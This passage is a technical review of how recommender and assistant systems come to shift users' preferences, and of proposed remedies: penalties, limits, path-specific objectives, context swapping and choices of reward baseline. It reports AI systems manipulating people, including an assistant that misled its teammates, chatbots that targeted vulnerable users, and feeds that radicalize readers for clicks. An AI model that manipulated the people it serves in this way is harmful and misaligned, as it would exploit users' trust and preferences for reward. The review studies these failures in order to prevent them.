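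The sum is a weak test of whether the penalty is a good idea, because it uses the same three terms, with the same weights, that the penalized policies were trained to maximize. Their high scores mainly show that the training worked. The ranking doesn't depend much on the equal weights, though. Unpenalized reinforcement learning would score higher than the penalized version only if engagement counted more than five times as much as each of the other terms. Plots of the users' preferences also show that the penalized version kept those preferences closer to both references.

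Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. By comparison, Kuaishou's OneRec system raised time spent in the company's apps by around 1%. An operator could choose smaller penalties, but the experiment doesn't show how much protection those would give.

### Forecasts that flattered the worst policies

On a real platform, designers would have to judge a policy by the simulator's forecast of its scores. Carroll and colleagues compared these forecasts with the true scores for the four policies trained by reinforcement learning:

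| Policy | True sum | Forecast sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on test users, unpenalized | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on test users, penalized | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the simulator, unpenalized | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the simulator, penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

In both pairs, the forecast correctly favored the penalized policy. Across all four, it swapped the two best, whose true scores were close.

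The errors were largest for the policies that designers would most need to detect. For the unpenalized policy trained on test users, the true distance from natural shifts was 8.58, but the forecast was 3.53. The simulator predicted that the policy's users would still have liked most of their choices if they had been served a random feed, but they would have mildly disliked them. The forecast was accurate enough to choose between policies as different as these, but a designer who approved any policy with a forecast distance below 4 would have approved this one.

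Training in the simulator carries a related risk, because a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The unpenalized policy trained there scored lower on all three measures than the one trained on test users. Its users ended up just as far from their initial preferences and engaged less.

### When the choice model is wrong

All these tests gave the network the correct choice model. When Carroll and colleagues used the wrong consistency values instead, the preference estimates remained fairly close to the benchmark. Larger errors in the choice model worsened both the estimates and the network's predictions of choices in the validation data. Since a platform can observe choices, the researchers suggest using the accuracy of these predictions as a guide to better choice models.

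Checking how well a model predicts users' choices can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) simulated 500 users choosing from four items at a time, then fitted both correct and incorrect choice models to the data. When users followed the logit model, the incorrect exponomial model predicted their choices almost as well as the correct one, with an accuracy of 47.5% compared with 47.7% and an average loss of 1.188 compared with 1.184.

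The two models differ in how a new option affects the shares of existing ones. Suppose people choose one item over another 88% of the time, and then a third item attracts a quarter of all choices. Under the logit model, both original items lose the same proportion of their share, so the weaker one falls from 12% to 9%. Under the exponomial model, weak options lose proportionally more, so the weaker item falls to 5%.

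Krause and Oosterhuis also used each model to predict what users would choose from all the items held back for testing. On a measure of error where 0 is perfect, the correct model scored 0.03 and the exponomial model 7.95. Using the wrong model barely changed each user's predicted ranking of the items, so the mistake matters less for a platform that only needs rankings. Forecasting a new policy raises a similar problem, because the policy may show slates unlike any in the records. A choice model can pass the validation test and still be badly wrong about those slates.

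One proposed method learns the choice model from data together with the preferences. It was close to the best on every measure, whichever choice rule the simulated users followed. But those users had fixed preferences and made up to 500 choices each. When preferences can also change, a platform has to distinguish changes in what people want from changes in how consistently they choose.

For example, someone who picks politics over sports 73% of the time may value politics 1 unit more and choose with a consistency of 1, or value it 0.25 units more and choose with a consistency of 4. If the figure later rises to 98%, either the difference in value or the consistency may have quadrupled. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can predict exactly the same choices. This ambiguity caused no trouble in their experiment because the network had the consistency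 value for every point on the circle.

### Policies unlike those in the records

The training data were also unusually favorable. None of the recommenders that produced them responded to the user. In half of the trajectories, each slate concentrated on one randomly chosen direction. In the other half, 80% of the slates were the even mix that the random feed shows, and the rest concentrated on a random direction. The data were therefore close to those of a randomized experiment, and 40% of all slates came from the policy that defined natural shifts.

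What a working recommender shows people depends on how they were already changing, so a network trained on its records may count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the slates. The records also include few people who were shown something very different from what the recommender predicted they would want. Carroll and colleagues hope that platforms have data from many diverse policies. Even so, a new policy that keeps pushing users in one direction will produce histories that are rare in the network's training data, which probably explains why its forecasts were worst for such policies.

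Researchers outside a platform often have no record of the slates shown to users. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) proposes a "recommender-neutral" user model for this situation. The model averages over the recommenders a platform might plausibly be using, so that it depends less on any one of them.

Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, used such a model to simulate behavior under known recommenders, then tried to identify the recommender from that behavior alone. They used an academic citation network as a stand-in for social media. In the case they report in detail, assuming the correct recommender gave 98.4% accuracy in predicting connections, compared with 96.4% for the closest rival and 84.5% for assuming no recommender. The gap between the top two was about as large as the variation between test runs.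 The results suggest that a recommender leaves traces in its users' behavior, but they don't show that anyone can subtract those traces to recover what people would have wanted without it.

### A user model fitted to Netflix viewers

Carroll and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model with much the same structure to real data from about two million US Netflix users, who chose from roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days. A neural network turns each person's viewing history into a list of preferences. A logit model, which gives recommended titles a bonus, then turns these preferences into the probability that the person watches each title or nothing.

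Netflix's recommender makes some of its choices at random to learn from them. The researchers used this variation to separate the effect of recommending a title from the fact that the user would probably have watched it anyway. They then tested how well their model predicted whether people watch another title or nothing at all when Netflix shows a title less often. The test was a five-week experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of the others. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

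The researchers used the model to simulate feeds that Netflix wasn't running. Replacing the current recommender with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and going back to a method Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce it by 4%.

This is good evidence that a platform can build a realistic user model and test it against an experiment. However, the test covered how people substitute one title for another, not how their tastes develop. Because the model updates preferences after each title, Netflix could in principle use it to compare how different recommendation policies would change people's preferences. The study instead compares the feeds by how much people would watch and how widely viewing would spread across the catalog. Forecasts of people's tastes would need a separate check, such as following the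 experimental groups for months after their feeds had returned to normal.

Zielnicki and colleagues also point out that recommendations have an effect partly because people trust the recommender. The model holds this trust constant under a random feed, but people would soon learn to ignore such a feed, so the true losses would probably be larger than estimated. A forecast of preference shifts would have the same weakness if people responded differently to a recommender once they knew what it was like.

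### Preferences that nobody can observe

Even a perfect forecast of what people will choose would not establish what they want. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing from a list of ten hotels. She hasn't experienced any of them, so her choice is a guess about which she will like. Her later review may describe how the stay differed from her expectations or how hard it was to book, neither of which is necessarily a preference.

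Carroll and colleagues treat a preference as whatever explains a person's current choices, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences. Someone who wants to spend less time on gambling videos but keeps opening them would appear to have a growing taste for gambling. A policy that helped this person stop would move them away from their measured preferences, so the method might penalize it.

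The test users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people can close the app or deliberately hold back, like the users modeled in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. Carroll and colleagues note that adding a "none of these" option to each slate would remove the forced choice. Deliberate resistance would be harder to capture, because the records would have to include people who noticed a recommender's influence and responded to it.

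A more basic objection is that satisfying preferences may be the wrong standard. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) criticizes the common view that recommenders benefit people by satisfying their preferences. All three terms in the penalized objective are based on some version of this view and differ only in which preferences they use. Choosing which preferences to use is a problem for any system whose users change.

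### Whether a random feed is natural

A random feed has no strategy, but exposure alone can change people, as it did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. A random feed also reflects the makeup of the catalog. If creators upload ten sensational videos for every careful one, people will see roughly that mix, and a growing taste for sensational videos would count as natural. This problem couldn't arise in the experiment with the circle because the catalog covered all directions equally.

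People also find out what they like by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that how much they learn depends on both how many goods they have tried and which ones they tried together. If two goods always come together, for example, people can't easily tell which one they enjoyed. A provider can therefore affect how fast people discover their tastes. A random selection from millions of songs might almost never include bebop, so a recommender that helped someone discover that they love it would appear to have pulled them away from their natural development.

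Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the right reference depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be the change that a human tutor would bring about. They accept that no intervention is a suitable reference for limiting manipulation, but not when a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction, because staying close to the reference would then mean leaving the person on that path.

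### Limits instead of penalties

Kanwal and Tran also replace the penalty with a limit. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $d$ a measure of distance. A policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step, and } \sum_t \Delta_t \le B.$$

Enough extra engagement can outweigh a penalty for shifting users, but it can't make up for exceeding a limit. The total budget $B$ also restricts lasting changes more than brief ones. With $\delta_{\max} = 0.05$ and $B = 0.5$, a policy that moved someone 0.04 away from the reference would stay within the per-step limit. If the person moved back after five steps, the policy would have used 0.2 of the 0.5 budget. If the change lasted, the policy would exceed the budget at the thirteenth step.

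Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they are from the reference, so a policy could use the whole allowance in a single step. The formula could also miss changes if a designer applied it to the average preferences of a whole population, because a policy that pushed half the users to the left and half to the right by the same amount could leave the average unchanged and pass.

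The paper reports no experiments and leaves others to choose the distance, the limits and the reference policy. Enforcing the limits would also require estimating how the same people would have developed under the reference policy, the task on which Carroll and colleagues' networks performed worst.

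## Ways to remove the reward for changing users

Instead of penalizing a recommender for changing its users, designers can try to arrange its training so that it gains nothing by changing them.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, in which several learners train at once in copies of the same environment and swap environments at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier has moved to another copy by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner receives it.

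In the prisoner's dilemma unit test, population-based training (PBT) spread cooperation because learners that kept cooperating received the extra 1 that cooperating adds to the next reward. Swapping learners between copies of the environment gives that extra 1 to whichever learner arrives next. If two learners enter equally favorable environments, the one that cooperates earns 1/2 less, so PBT tends to copy the defector, as the designers want. The number of learners must exceed the number of steps between rounds of PBT copying, or a learner could return to an earlier environment and benefit from its own influence before PBT ranks the learners.

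Swapping also stopped Q-learners from cooperating most of the time. It worked least well with ten learners and copying after every step, when cooperation still reached 20%, possibly because copying fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a cooperator often follows another cooperator and benefits from its cooperation.

Swapping failed in the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the site develop different audiences. A recommender that has adapted to one audience may not suit the next one.

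Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain this more fully in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. With 20 copies of the site, a learner returns to each one every 20 steps and finds users whose interests it helped to change, so rotation weakens the incentive without removing it. Rotation also doesn't provide a fair test of a recommendation, which would compare users who were identical until it was made. The copies diverge after they start, so a learner meets users whom other learners have already changed in different ways.

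When Farquhar and colleagues ran context swapping on the news site, it slowed the recommenders' learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted more.

A company with a single recommender has no other learners to rotate, but when it compares several versions in a live test, it could move groups of users between them. No version would then get all the credit for changes it had caused in its users.

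### Scoring actions as if they left users unchanged

Farquhar and colleagues instead change how training scores an action. They first separate out the *delicate state*, the parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political opinions. Designers may not know which opinions a system should encourage, or may think it wrong for a system to encourage any. The rest is *robust state*, such as the bandwidth a recommendation uses, which designers can easily account for in the reward.

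Under a *path-specific objective*, training scores each action as follows:

1. Choose a default action and forecast how the delicate state would develop after it.
2. Simulate the action under consideration, but give the delicate state its forecast values, whatever the action would really have done to it.
3. Add up the rewards in this simulation.

Let $a$ be the action, $\bar{a}$ the default and $Z_a$ the delicate state that would follow from $a$. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, where $U$ is the total reward. The path-specific objective replaces this with

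$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})].$$

In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows from the action into the delicate state, here the user's opinions. No path then runs from the action through those opinions to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them.

In the earlier news app example, opening with five provocative articles raised the expected number of clicks from 10 to 12. If the simulation holds the reader's opinions at what they would have been without provocation, the other 15 articles keep their 50% click rate and get only 7.5 clicks, so provocation scores worse than leaving the reader alone.

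Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the shorter route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
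| Push the person | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person stayed on the path, so under that scoring, pushing doesn't open the short way. It takes the long way and earns 1.

The path-specific agent's lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If the designers subtracted 11 for that harm, the standard agent's total would fall to −1 and the path-specific agent's would stay at 1. They could just add that penalty in this simple case, but the method is meant for cases where they don't know what the penalty should be.

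The agent also adapts to changes it has no incentive to cause. The researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short route, since the person was already in the river. A recommender trained this way could adapt to a user's new interest in politics without having an incentive to create that interest.

### What to hold constant

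The method needs a forecast of the delicate state, which Farquhar and colleagues call a baseline. They suggest three kinds:

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | When designers might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Its value when the system makes the decision | They expect little change |
| State | What a rule about its usual development predicts | They know how it tends to change by itself |
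| Policy | What it would become under a trusted default policy | They can simulate the whole system |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. With any baseline, the forecast must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the incentive to change users returns.

Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's current preferences. This *frozen preference model* is a fixed baseline.

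Except for effects within a single step, experiments can't measure a path-specific effect directly. An experimenter would have to show someone an article, then observe their later clicks with the article's effect on their opinions removed. A simulator can produce this situation, so the method, like the safe-shift penalty, depends on a good model of users.

### Less drift in the news simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines on Krueger's news site. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may win loyalty by serving people well but shouldn't try to change their interests.

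One experiment left the recommenders' ordinary training alone and changed only the score that population-based training (PBT) used to decide which recommenders to copy. The new score evaluated recommendations against baseline interests instead of users' actual interests. The fixed baseline used the interests that users started with. The policy baseline used the interests they would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's interest in their favorite type of article grew slightly at every step.

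Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed stayed about the same as under ordinary PBT. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

Interests still drifted because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing users the same topics. The path-specific objective can remove the extra drift that PBT selects for, but not the drift caused by accurate recommendations.

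### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive protects users only if side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *stable* when side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a software project that can be deleted only by typing its name, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker. Their method suits things that are similarly hard to damage by accident and easy to damage on purpose.

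They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. They know of no way to prove that something is stable, though a single example of ordinary behavior causing harm can disprove it. The shift in opinions among people who switched to X's algorithm gives some reason to doubt that political opinions are stable.

Armstrong and Gorman (*Counterfactual control incentives*, 2021) explain how influence can persist after the incentive is removed. They imagine an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns a reward when those players buy items. Two swords in the game are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. A new player who loses to an opponent with the flashy sword concludes that the sword made the difference and buys it.

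The designers try to prevent this by rewarding the AI for what the player would have bought with their original opinion of the items, everything else being equal. This works if a match affects the player's opinion of the items separately from their general knowledge of the game. A newcomer who loses to either sword learns that swords beat wooden spoons. If they still had their original opinion of the items, they would then buy the cheaper sword, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

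The condition "everything else being equal" does not hold if the player's knowledge and opinions change together. The matches that raise purchases by teaching the player something may also distort the player's opinion of the items. If they do, the AI will choose them even though the distortion itself earns nothing. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong warned that an agent in this position can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player's opinion on purpose.

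The same thing could happen in a news feed. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of clicking on a measured article and a 60% chance of clicking on an extreme one, and that each extreme article makes the next more appealing. A system that scores articles as if the reader's opinions were fixed still picks the extreme article. It then makes its next choice based on the reader's new opinions, which favor extreme articles even more. The reader could become radicalized even though the system was never rewarded for changing their opinions.

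The researchers who proposed the construction agreed that side effects could remain, and renamed their concept "instrumental control incentive" to make the difference clearer.

One commenter gave an example where the construction does help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A first post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks it comes to like pandas enough to click on the rest. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary system chooses pandas. A system that ignores the change in the user's opinion predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it chooses cats.

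The commenter also pointed out that designers could protect the game player's knowledge as well as the player's opinion of the items. Each additional thing they protect leaves the AI with fewer ways to increase purchases, and if they protected enough, using the AI would be little better than choosing opponents at random.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes methods of this kind as hiding incentives, because they train the system with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state. In practice, changing users may still produce clicks, so a company that trained several recommenders this way and kept the one with the most real clicks could bring the incentive back.

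### When earlier and later selves disagree

A baseline determines which preferences the system uses to score an action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any choice of baseline gives acceptable results in general.

They extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, allows the person's evaluations to change:

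$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as their values, beliefs or mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.

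A person in one cognitive state can evaluate what happens to them in another. For example, someone may now object to a future in which a machine has manipulated them into being content. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

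| Bob's outlook | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the system acts three times:

| Policy | Total according to original Bob | Total according to conspiracy-theorist Bob | Total as Bob feels at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

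Each Bob prefers the policy that suits his own outlook, so the problem is ambiguous. The last column corresponds to a recommender trained on clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. This recommender would accept a loss of 100 at the first step to gain 100 at every later one.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if that person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. They chose it partly because Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation showed that side effects can be substantial.

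### Eight objectives

They compared eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, using Bob's case and several others. In one, Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI assistant could encourage him to become one, but he dislikes the life once he has it. In another, a feed that shows ordinary news by default could instead show clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which leaves them disillusioned with the feed.

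| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
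| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
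| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward permits even more influence than real-time reward, because it ignores the user's earlier preferences. In Bob's case, a single step is enough to favor influence, because showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 by the preferences he ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, since people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

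Initial reward seems safer, and a frozen preference model uses it, but it can lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would push him back toward those beliefs if he later changed his mind.

Derek's case is a problem for most methods that hold preferences constant. Without the assistant he would still want to be a poet, so poetry scores highly under both his initial and his natural preferences. A system that uses either will encourage him and won't count his later unhappiness. The path-specific objective with a policy baseline resembles the natural shifts reward, so it can have the same fault. The penalty Carroll's group proposed in 2022 combines rewards based on initial and natural preferences with real-time reward, but this doesn't guarantee a good result when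 the three differ.

A system that maximizes real-time reward can even act in a way that every version of a user opposes. Suppose a user rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, but after being influenced rates them 25 and 20. The user prefers being left alone both before and after the influence. Over ten steps, though, leaving the user alone earns 50, while influencing them at every step but the last earns 185, because the influenced user gives higher ratings to everything.

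The two objectives that handled all three cases well did so by having the system do nothing or keep the default. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, so it also rules out changes that people would welcome. ParetoUD allows influence if every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another.

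ParetoUD can be useful when a person's possible selves agree about something. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career. Bob's original self, however, rejects every policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so ParetoUD permits only doing nothing.

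A personal trainer example shows a possible drawback of such caution. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energized and is glad it did. Her evaluations have the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that relies on those numbers alone must treat the two alike. If it leaves Bob alone, it must also leave Diana alone. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the feed should leave Bob alone needs a reason other than those numbers.

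### Changing how far ahead the system looks

Shortening the horizon isn't a general solution either, because it discourages some kinds of influence and encourages others. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields more reward only if the system acts at least three times, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But a myopic feed chooses clickbait because it ignores the reward it later loses by disillusioning its users, just as a myopic system would show too many ads.

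Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple class of problems in which outcomes are certain and one action permanently changes how the person evaluates things. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then changing the person is optimal under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the system loses in making the change, because it loses that reward only once.

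A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers intend. Suppose engineers train a model to predict how long a user's session will last after each recommendation. The recommender always picks the video with the longest predicted session, and the engineers keep retraining the model on the results. Each retraining measures how well the current policy does in the long run, and each deployment switches to a better policy. Carroll and colleagues note that this is policy iteration, which leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. On real platforms, prediction errors, changing users and later adjustments to the ranking all weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

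### Objections and later proposals

A defender of real-time reward might argue that if Bob's numbers are correct, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since he will be happier overall. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a person's evaluations at different times can be compared and added up on one scale, which philosophers dispute. Their reply is strong because ratings such as clicks or stars don't share a common scale for the person before and after a change.

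Original Bob could also object more strongly when the system will act more often, so that his objection always outweighs the later rewards. But conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

Carroll and colleagues agree that once designers have chosen an objective, an ordinary Markov decision process could replace the framework by including the person's outlook in the state. But it doesn't help designers choose the objective. If they reward the system according to what the person thinks at each step, they have picked real-time reward, perhaps without noticing.

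The framework is limited because it assumes that designers know every reward function a person could have and how the person moves between them, and that the system has some way of doing nothing. It also can't directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, but her first request was partly about which of her future wishes should count. The researchers suggest letting people directly evaluate changes in their preferences.

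Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal addresses part of this problem by separating preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. On this account, Alice's craving and her plan to eat well can both be real preferences. The distinction could help an assistant recognize the conflict, but it doesn't determine which preference the assistant should follow, since a long-held plan may also be out of date.

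Kanwal and Tran want designers to manage how preferences develop, under several conditions. Changes should be coherent, rest on good information, have the person's considered approval, stay within limits on manipulation, and leave the person better able to act under uncertainty. This allows more influence than a rule against all change. They point out that schools and public health services already shape people's preferences deliberately, and that many people regard this as part of what those institutions are for.

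Checking for considered approval would be hard in practice, because asking people what they want can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favorably when researchers described it by its survival rate instead of its death rate. An assistant that asked Alice whether she approved of her new eating habits could affect her answer by how it worded the question. If training rewarded the assistant for her approval, it would have an incentive to choose wording that made her say yes.

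## Does exploiting users require an internal model of them?

Path-specific objectives and penalties for preference shifts both require designers to build a model of how users change. How to audit a recommender depends partly on whether it needs such a model of its own to exploit users. If it does, auditors could look for the model and use it to find the predicted effects of each recommendation. If it doesn't, failing to find a model is no evidence that the recommender is harmless.

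### Four things a "model of users" can mean

A system can hold information about user dynamics in at least four forms:

- A *planning model* predicts how a user will change after each possible recommendation. The system tries out sequences of recommendations on the model and picks the best.
- A *belief state* is a probability distribution over hidden facts about the user, such as their political leaning, given everything observed so far.
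- *Learned values* estimate the total reward that will follow each recommendation. They reflect how users change without describing the change.
- *Training-side information* exists only in the simulator or in the process that selects policies, not in the finished policy.

The learners described so far differ in which of these they are known to have:

| Learner | Known source of information about how people change |
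|---|---|
| The assistant that modeled its teammates' trust in order to mislead them | Planning model |
| The Q-learner that provoked users of the political feed | Learned values |
| The myopic Q-learner that cooperated with its past self | None beyond two average rewards, which consecutive matching actions had skewed |
| The unit-test learners with population-based training | Training side: the outer loop's rankings |
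| The adversary that steered volunteers toward one square | Training side: a network fitted to human choices |
| The chatbots that targeted vulnerable users | Training side: simulated users' ratings |

The adversary and the chatbots are neural networks, so they may also have formed beliefs or a planning model during training, but their success doesn't show whether they did.

The unit tests already show that a learner doesn't need an internal model to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward. A learner with one or two adjustable numbers can do it, and that is too few to model anything. But that learner does the same thing at every step. Exploiting many different people usually means treating them differently, which requires more information.

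### What a table of values contains

A Q-learner predicts how much reward each recommendation will bring, not what the user will do next. But once it is fully trained, one can calculate the user's response probabilities from its table of predicted rewards.

Suppose each state is the complete record of what a user has seen and clicked. A recommendation can then lead to only two new states, the old record plus a click or the old record plus a non-click. Let $p$ be the probability of a click, which earns a reward of 1, and let $g$ be the discount factor. Let $V_1$ be the highest value in the table for the state after a click, and $V_0$ the highest for the state after none. Once the table has converged, the value of the recommendation is

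$$Q = p(1 + gV_1) + (1-p)\,gV_0,$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{Q - gV_0}{1 + gV_1 - gV_0}.$$

Engineers chose $g$, and the table contains all the other values on the right-hand side of the equation. For example, if $g = 0.9$, $V_1 = 6$, $V_0 = 5$ and $Q = 5.26$, then $p = 0.76/1.9 = 0.4$.

The calculation works poorly when the denominator is close to zero, which happens when a click reduces later reward by about as much as it adds now. With $V_1 = 5$ and $V_0 = 6$, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in $Q$ shifts $p$ by 10 percentage points. A table that is still in training may therefore give only a rough estimate of $p$.

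Repeating the calculation for every record and recommendation produces a simulator of the user. The simulator starts from a record, calculates $p$, draws a click or a non-click at random, adds the result to the record and repeats.

The table even contains enough information to distinguish changing users from learning about them. Suppose the calculated chance that a reader will click on a left-wing post is 30%. If the feed shows a right-wing post first, the reader has a 10% chance of clicking on it, after which the figure for the left-wing post is 20%, and a 90% chance of not clicking, after which it is 35%. The weighted average is 33.5%. If the right-wing post only revealed the reader's leaning, the average would have stayed at 30%, because the possible increases and decreases in an estimate must balance when weighted by their probabilities. The extra 3.5 points are the effect of showing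 the post, provided nothing else changed in between.

Each probability $p$ is an average over everyone with the same record. Alice and Bob share an entry in the table because they clicked on the same articles, even though their reasons differed. The political feed's states also left out the order of the posts, so its table averages over different orders too.

An engineer could use the calculated probabilities to plan for a different goal, such as a feed that doesn't change users' opinions. The Q-learner can't do this because it only picks the action with the highest value. It therefore has the information a world model would contain but doesn't use it as a world model.

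### What remains when only the policy is left

Suppose engineers keep only the best recommendation for each record and delete the values. In the numerical example, let the next-best recommendation be worth 5.07. With the other values unchanged, the chosen recommendation remains the best as long as its click probability is above 30%, so the policy is the same whether the true probability is 31% or 90%.

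Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much such a policy reveals. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, and start with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is best for a single reward function then provides exactly

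$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for discounted, averaged and almost all finite-horizon totals.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, swapping the transition probabilities of the actions on which they differ turns an environment where one is best into an environment where the other is best. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so learning which policy is best rules out all but $1/m^n$ of the environments.

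A feed that chooses among three sources for each of 1,000 possible click records has only $3^{1000}$ possible policies, so its policy can contain at most 1,585 bits of information. Describing how users respond would take 3,000 click probabilities, one for each source and record, so the policy holds at most about half a bit per probability. Click records don't fit the theorem exactly, since a record can only grow, but the upper limit still holds because it depends only on the number of policies. A policy trained for one goal can thus contain a partial but very coarse model of its users.

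### When competence requires a world model

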